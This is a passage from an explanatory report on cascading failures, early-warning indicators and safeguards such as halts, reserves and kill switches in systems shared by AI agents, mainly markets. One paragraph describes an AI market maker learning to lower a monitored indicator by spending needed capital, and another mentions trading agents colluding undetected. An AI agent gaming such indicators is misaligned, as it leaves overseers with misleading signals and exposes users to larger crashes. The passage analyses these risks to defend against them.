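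In some systems, variance and autocorrelation fall rather than rise as a collapse becomes more likely. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus and Gelbaum, 2019) describes systems in which this happens because the range of safe conditions narrows while the pull back to normal strengthens.

Agents that overreact also lower autocorrelation. In the example of the shared server, where agents react to spare capacity with strength r, each round multiplies a small deviation from the normal load by φ = 2 − r. At r = 2.5, φ is −0.5, so the load overshoots by half as much each time and soon settles. At r = 2.9, φ is −0.9 and the load settles more slowly. Above r = 3, it never settles. As r rises towards 3, autocorrelation therefore falls towards −1 instead of rising towards 1, but variance still rises because it depends on φ². In *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations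 with deep learning*, Bury, Dylewsky and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on five kinds of threshold in systems that change in discrete steps, so their method is better suited to agents that act in rounds.

Warning signals can also appear before harmless changes. According to *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026), critical slowing down can precede gradual transitions as well as catastrophic ones, so it does not indicate how bad the change will be.

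### Too little time, and agents that react to alarms

The E-mini fell for only 13 minutes in the 2010 flash crash. An indicator that needs 1,000 observations would take almost 17 hours to collect them at one a minute. Software that records its state every hundredth of a second could collect them in ten seconds, but successive readings are useful only if the system changes noticeably between them. A warning a few seconds ahead would be too late for a person to act on, though another program could respond to it.

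Agents may change their behavior once they know about an alarm. If trading agents expect others to sell after a warning, each has a reason to sell first, and a false alarm can cause the crash it predicts. A correct alarm can also look false. If operators add spare capacity after a warning and nothing happens, no one can tell from the record whether they prevented a failure or reacted to a false alarm.

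An agent that loses reward whenever an indicator rises might learn to lower the indicator without making the system safer. An AI market maker, for example, could spend the capital it needs for large price movements on smoothing out small ones. Recovery from small disturbances would look fast until the capital ran out. Du Plessis and colleagues describe a similar problem with well-meant interventions, which can make a system more stable by one measure while reducing the size of the shock it can survive. Operators could keep some indicators out of the agents' training and compare them with the ones the agents can influence.

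### A system that is already critical

Most of these indicators depend on a change over time, but a system that has organized itself to its critical point is no longer approaching it, so φ stays close to 1 and variance stays high, with no trend in either. The standard procedure would detect nothing, even though a very large avalanche could begin at any moment. TipPFN has the same problem because the distance it estimates would always be near zero.

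An indicator's level would still be informative. Bouchaud points out that systems near the edge of stability amplify outside shocks and stay correlated over very long times. If operators saw φ at 0.99 month after month, they would know that small disturbances could spread far and that more slack would help.

Even with these indicators, operators would not know when the next large avalanche would come. In a branching process at R = 0.99, about one avalanche in 600 has more than 10,000 events. If one avalanche starts every day, the chance of one that large in the next 30 days is about 5%. That chance is the same whether the last large avalanche happened yesterday or ten years ago.

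Systems that only hover around their critical point may be more predictable, because their avalanches tend to start when the load is high. An operator who could track the load would know which periods were more dangerous, even without a long-term trend.

Detailed knowledge of the present state is more useful for predicting avalanches than a long history. In the three-by-three sandpile described earlier, four cells held three grains before the avalanche and the other five held fewer. The next grain sets off six topplings if it lands on one of those four cells, and none otherwise. Anyone who can see the whole grid therefore knows that the chance of an avalanche of six is four in nine. An observer who knew only the average number of grains per cell, or only the list of past avalanches, could not work this out.

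Operators of a shared system could make a similar map by simulating the system and triggering each possible fault in turn. A system of a thousand agents has a thousand single-agent failures to test, and about half a million pairs. The resulting list would identify dangerous faults but not predict when a cascade would happen, and it would become outdated as the agents used up or rebuilt their margins.

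### What operators of AI agents could record

Operators of AI agents could collect the data such a map requires more easily than ecologists can, because software can log its own actions. Researchers have tried some of the necessary measurements, mostly in simulations.

| Measurement | What it would show | Tried so far |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered actions per action | Whether cascades die out | By Lesmana and colleagues, in simulated learners |
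| Correlation of responses to the same input | Risk of common-cause failure | By Kohli, using tests of real language models |
| Recovery time after small faults | Approach to an overload or tipping point | Apparently not in groups of AI agents |
| Remaining margins | How large a disturbance the system can absorb | Indirectly, in markets and supply networks |
| Shared dependencies | Which single faults would affect many agents | By Kohli, for the concentration of chatbot providers |

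To count triggered actions, operators would need each agent to record which message, price or event led to each of its actions. This would avoid much of the uncertainty in estimates based only on timing, such as those from the Hawkes model. Venkatesh and Cui recorded such links between messages. An agent's account of why it acted may be wrong, so operators should check a sample of these records by replaying the situation without the supposed cause.

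The most important correlation between agents is in their failures. If two agents each fail on 1% of inputs and their failures are independent, both fail on one input in 10,000. If they instead fail together on one in 200, joint failures are 50 times as common. Operators could measure the rate of joint failures before deployment by giving every agent the same set of unusual inputs. Kohli's fragility index for AI-managed wealth already uses correlations between models, but it forecasts losses from synchronized selling, not the approach of a critical point.

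Recovery time may be the easiest measurement to add. An operator could introduce a small, harmless fault once a day, such as a hundred extra requests, and time how long its effects last. If half of the extra backlog is gone after seven rounds, φ is about 0.91. If this later takes 14 rounds, φ has risen to about 0.95. The operator knows when each fault began and how large it was, so changes in ordinary traffic are less likely to distort the result than if the operator only observed the system. The test would still miss thresholds that only a large disturbance can reach.

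Margins and dependencies are harder to measure across companies because companies have commercial reasons to keep them secret. Public data can also disappear. Binance no longer publishes its detailed records of forced sales, so Garcia Seuma had to infer them from indirect signs, such as changes in the total value of open positions.

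## Ways to keep shared systems away from the critical point

Operators can make a large cascade less likely even if they cannot predict when one will begin. They can keep more spare capacity, slow the spread of failures, make agents less alike or shut agents down. All of these have drawbacks, and some can backfire in a self-organizing system.

### What thinner margins should cost

Suppose ten faults a year start cascades in a shared system, and each event in a cascade does $10,000 of damage. The average cascade has 1/(1 − R) events, so the expected damage is $100,000/(1 − R) a year. Suppose also that operators save $10,000 a year for each 0.001 they add to R by thinning their margins.

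| R | Expected annual damage | Added damage if R rises by 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $200,000 | $400 |
| 0.9 | $1 million | $10,100 |
| 0.99 | $10 million | $1.1 million |

As a group, the operators gain from trimming margins until R is about 0.9. But if 1,000 operators share the damage equally, each has a reason to keep trimming them until R is about 0.997, where the average cascade has more than 300 events instead of ten.

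A charge equal to the added damage would close this gap. Operators would stop cutting at about R = 0.9, where the charge starts to exceed the saving. It would make fragility part of what operators optimize, which would address Bouchaud's warning about objectives that leave out resilience. Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised a similar possibility for AI in *Agents of change*, a speech given in June. She asked whether trading agents' objectives could include the aims of public policy. A firm that added such a penalty voluntarily would lose business to rivals that did not, so a regulator would probably have to require it.

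The right charge depends on R, which is hard to measure. If a regulator assumes R = 0.5 when it is actually 0.9, the charge covers only about 4% of the added damage. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that when costs are uncertain and damage rises steeply, a fixed limit tends to work better than a price. Damage rises steeply near a critical point, which favors required reserves over a charge.

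Required reserves raise prices for customers, but no competitor can undercut the rest by holding less unless it operates where the rule does not apply. Operators must also be able to use the reserve in an emergency. The economist Charles Goodhart compared an untouchable reserve to a taxi that a late traveler cannot hire because a rule requires one taxi to be waiting at the station at all times. Bank regulators therefore relax some requirements in a crisis. In March 2020, the Bank of England cut the countercyclical capital buffer, an extra requirement that it can raise in good times, from 1% to zero.

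### How a trading halt breaks a feedback loop

Suppose bad news lowers share prices by 4%, and each fall forces borrowers to sell, which causes a further fall three quarters as large. Prices drop by 4%, then 3%, then 2.25%, and end up 16% lower. If the exchange instead halts trading after the second drop, when prices are down 7%, no new prices appear, so no new forced sales begin. Borrowers can add money to their accounts, and buyers can look for bargains. If this makes each further fall only a quarter as large as the one before, prices drop one more percentage point after trading resumes, for a total of 8%.

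If nothing changes during the halt, the forced sales resume where they stopped and prices still fall by 16%. A halt therefore helps only if buyers, money or information arrive during it. The five-second pause of 2010 seems to have been long enough for automated traders, but people who have to move money between accounts need longer.

The main objection to trading halts is that traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose selling now costs a trader 0.5%, while being unable to sell during a halt would cost 4% on average. Selling now is worthwhile if the chance of a halt is above 12.5%. Each sale lowers the price and makes a halt more likely, which gives the remaining traders more reason to sell. AI agents that know the halt rule could all decide to sell at the same moment.

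China introduced market-wide circuit breakers, or automatic trading halts, in January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached the 5% limit and then, about seven minutes after trading resumed, the 7% limit. On 7 January, the market closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rule that night.

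These events fit the magnet effect but do not prove it. Investors were also worried about weak manufacturing, a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. Share prices kept falling later that month without the circuit breakers. The speed of the final falls is better evidence than their size, because traders who expected the market to close had to sell before prices fell another two percentage points.

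US rules leave more room between limits. Trading stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7%, and again at 13%, and stops for the day only at 20%. In March 2020 the index reached the 7% limit on four days. On three of them it ended lower than at the halt, and on 16 March it closed down 12%, but it never reached the 13% limit. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. Nobody can observe what prices would have done without the halts, but these four days show that a halt need not draw prices to the next limit.

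A halt can still fail if it covers only part of a market, as in the pound's fall of 2016, or if agents finish selling before it begins, as in Wang and Saxena's simulations of language-model traders.

### Retry limits and separate groups

Computer services can break loops with much smaller interventions. The hypothetical service described earlier could answer 1,000 requests a second, but 700 requests turned into 2,100 attempts when users' programs retried. If the operator limits retries to 10% of original requests, the total cannot exceed 770, and the service recovers without a shutdown. Software circuit breakers also limit repeated calls. After several failures, a program stops calling the failing service for a while, then sends a trial request before returning to normal.

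Agents can also contain a cascade by dividing their work into separate groups, but each group then has less spare capacity. In a sandpile model of two connected networks, Charles Brummitt, Raissa D'Souza and E. A. Leicht found that a moderate number of links reduced the largest cascades because each network could absorb some of the other's load. Too many links made very large cascades possible. Operators therefore need to find the right number of connections, since neither complete isolation nor complete sharing is generally safest.

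### Making agents less alike

Operators can limit the damage from a faulty update by giving it to a few agents first. Suppose an update gives each agent a 5% chance of failing each day. If 1,000 agents receive it at once, about 50 fail on the first day. If only 60 receive it, about three fail, and there is a 95% chance of at least one failure that reveals the problem. With ten agents, that chance is only 40%, so a first group that small would probably miss the problem on the first day.

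Staggering updates could have greatly reduced the damage in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. But operators have to weigh this protection against the risk of delaying a security patch. Breeden warns that attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it repairs, and then attack organizations that have not yet installed it.

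Running old and new versions together creates its own risks. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers and left old code on the eighth. On 1 August the old code sent millions of unintended orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A trial on a few agents should therefore test how old and new versions interact.

Using different AI models protects against a fault in one of them, but the models may still react to the same signal in the same way. In Kohli's simulation, varied selling rules helped more than varied models when a shock reached everyone. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) says AI is deepening connections across the financial system through common technologies and providers. Two firms can appear to use different agents while both rely on the same cloud company or news feed.

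Varied reactions can even remove a tipping point. In Bouchaud's restaurant, each departure caused two more because the values customers placed on the meal itself all fell within a $10 range. If those values were spread evenly between $0 and $30, each departure would cause only two thirds of another on average. A higher price would then empty the room gradually, and the owner would see the losses in time to reverse the increase.

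### Kill switches

A kill switch stops agents instead of slowing them. European rules require firms that use trading algorithms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. This protects the market from one faulty firm if the firm notices the fault. While Knight's engineers were looking for the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which increased the losses. Cancelling every order would have been safer than trying to repair the system under pressure.

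Breeden went further and asked whether a whole market might need such a safeguard, which could restrict or halt everyone's trading when malfunctioning AI models set off a collapse. Breeden raised this as a question for research and did not propose introducing one. In September 2026 the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation, according to *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026).

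Stopping agents suddenly could harm the people who rely on them. If AI market makers supply 60% of the buy orders near the current price and all of them stop, only 40% of those orders remain. A sale that would have lowered the price by 1% could then lower it by 2.5%. Stopping a trading agent also leaves its investments in place, so a fund could be stuck with a risky position and no program to manage it. If an agent that runs a hospital's purchasing is stopped, half its orders might be left unpaid.

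A staged shutdown would avoid some of this damage. Operators could first stop agents from taking new risks while letting them reduce existing ones, and then hand control to simpler programs or people. They would have to rehearse the handover, because staff who have not done the work for years may be too slow to take over. Traders might also sell early if they expected a shutdown, for the same reason they might sell before a trading halt.

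Someone must also have the authority to stop the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that one organization governs, systems that several organizations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company can stop its own agents and an exchange can suspend its members, but nobody can stop every agent on the open internet. Even an exchange's power to suspend is useful only if the operator can tell which orders come from AI agents. *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports a related concern from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, that institutions will need to establish which system began a transaction, for whom and with what authority.

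### How the Bank of England's position has developed

In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time. He named herding as a possible future risk, according to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. His speech the year before, *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), examined how AI models could threaten financial stability. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports his warning that trading agents might amplify shocks or collude without detection, and that heads of trading would be responsible if something went wrong.

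By April 2026 the Bank of England expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly", as firms adopted more advanced AI, according to its *response to tsc inquiry report on ai in financial services*. The Bank rejected the parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank was preparing tests for herding among AI agents. The Bank is doing this work with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Their Project Logos places language-model agents in a simulated market to find out which design features make them herd.

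In November 2026, Hall warned more broadly that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Two weeks later, the Bank of England wrote that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control both individual agents and their interactions.

According to Business Quarter, the Bank thinks AI agents still have limited use in systemically important financial functions, but it wants safeguards to develop as agents gain authority and independence. In an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of the firms that completed the full survey used agents that could act within defined restrictions, but only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. Herding and shared providers can cause large losses even in a subcritical market, so the Bank's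 concern does not depend on self-organized criticality.

### When preventing small failures makes large ones worse

Successful prevention can backfire. Suppose a forest gains a ton of dry undergrowth every year and has a 5% chance each year of a lightning fire that burns all of it. Firefighters could put out four fifths of these fires before they spread, lowering the chance to 1%. They could also burn the undergrowth on purpose whenever it reaches ten tons.

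| Policy | Average time between fires | Average fire | Fires larger than 100 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let every fire burn | 20 years | 20 tons | One in about 3,400 years |
| Put out four fifths of fires | 100 years | 100 tons | One in about 270 years |
| Also burn at ten tons | 9.6 years | 9.6 tons | None |

Under all three policies, an average of one ton burns each year, because everything that grows must eventually burn. Firefighting makes fires five times rarer overall but makes very large fires about 12 times more common.

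Something similar has happened in dry pine forests in the western United States. Frequent small fires once cleared the undergrowth, but a century of firefighting let it accumulate, and fires there now more often reach the treetops. The Yellowstone fires of 1988 are a weaker example, because much of that forest naturally burns in rare, very large fires and that summer was exceptionally dry.

The same effect appeared in OPA, a model of power grid blackouts. In some simulations, operators could prevent lines from failing as long as only a few were overloaded. Small blackouts became rarer, but large ones became more frequent. Preventing a small blackout in OPA also prevents the upgrade that would have followed it, while demand keeps growing.

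Preventing small failures leads to larger ones only if load builds up again on its own and small failures are an important way of relieving it. If a forest gains a ton of undergrowth each year and a tenth of the total rots, it never holds more than ten tons, so putting out small fires cannot lead to a 100-ton fire. Preventing small failures in a computer service is also safe if engineers remove the faults that cause them and nothing else uses up the margin.

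Operators of AI agents may not be in this safer position, because the agents themselves may add the load back. For example, if a control program prevents every small shortage, a purchasing agent may learn from the records that it can manage with less stock. The records no longer include the shortages that would have led it to keep stock at a safe level. Operators could compensate by including prevented failures in the agent's training data as if they had happened.

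### Starting small avalanches on purpose

The physicists Daniel Cajueiro and Roberto Andrade proposed in 2010 that operators could make large avalanches rarer by triggering small and medium ones. Ski resorts do this with explosives, and deliberate forest fires work the same way. In a market, an exchange could make heavily indebted traders reduce their positions in small steps on calm days, before a fall in prices forces them all to sell.

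It is hard to trigger a deliberate failure early enough to keep the avalanche small. In the three-by-three sandpile described earlier, a grain on any of the four full cells set off all six topplings, so a smaller avalanche was no longer possible. An operator would have needed a map of the connections and would have had to act several grains earlier. Deliberate failures also harm particular people to protect everyone else, and those people may demand compensation.

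Controlling a subcritical system may also drive it to criticality. Pierre-André Noël, Charles Brummitt and Raissa D'Souza found this in 2013 using a network sandpile in which a controller influences where avalanches start.

Some companies deliberately switch off parts of their own computer systems so that engineers can find and repair weaknesses. Netflix's program Chaos Monkey, for example, shuts down servers at random. The shutdowns themselves don't relieve load, so they help only if the repairs add slack or remove dangerous connections.

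Changing how a system is repaired may be safer than causing failures deliberately. In a model of a power network, Heiko Hoffmann and David Payton found that upgrading lines at random suppressed self-organized criticality, as did giving each broken line a new, randomly chosen limit. Both methods seem to break up groups of lines that are close to failure and would collapse together. The equivalent for AI agents would be to restore slack in randomly chosen places before anything fails, and to give repaired agents different limits.

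### Choosing measures when the cause is uncertain

Operators will often have to act before they know whether a system is critical, close to a tipping point or exposed to a common cause. The table compares how each measure would probably work in the three cases.

| Measure | Self-organized criticality | Tipping point | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| More reserves | Help until agents use up other margins | Give lasting protection if maintained | Help little if every copy fails |
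| Halts and retry limits | Stop avalanches, but load may build up | Can prevent or end a collapse | Start too late if agents fail at once |
| Separate groups | Limit the size of avalanches | Confine a collapse to one group | Help little if all groups share the fault |
| Different models and staggered updates | Can lower R | Make sudden shocks smaller | Help greatly with faults in one model or update |
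| Varied limits and reactions | Break up groups close to failure | Can turn a collapse into a gradual decline | Spread out reactions to a shared signal |
| Deliberate small failures | Can relieve load | Could start the collapse | Reveal some shared faults |
| Market-wide kill switch | Stops the avalanche, but not the loading | Could cause the collapse if users depend on agents | Stops faulty agents and healthy ones |
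| Independent fallback | Takes over load from failed parts | Lets an overloaded service recover | Continues to work if it does not share the fault |

Varying agents' limits and varying their reactions both help in all three cases. These measures are easy to implement, and the evidence for them comes from several kinds of model, but they don't protect against a software fault that disables every agent regardless of its settings.

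An independent fallback covers that gap. Breeden asks whether key financial firms should have completely separate systems to switch to, or whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions, as in a program that Ukraine launched for its banks in 2022. The fallback must run on different software and have enough capacity for a sudden rush of users. Operators must also keep that capacity free in normal times, although an agent rewarded for low costs would tend to use it.
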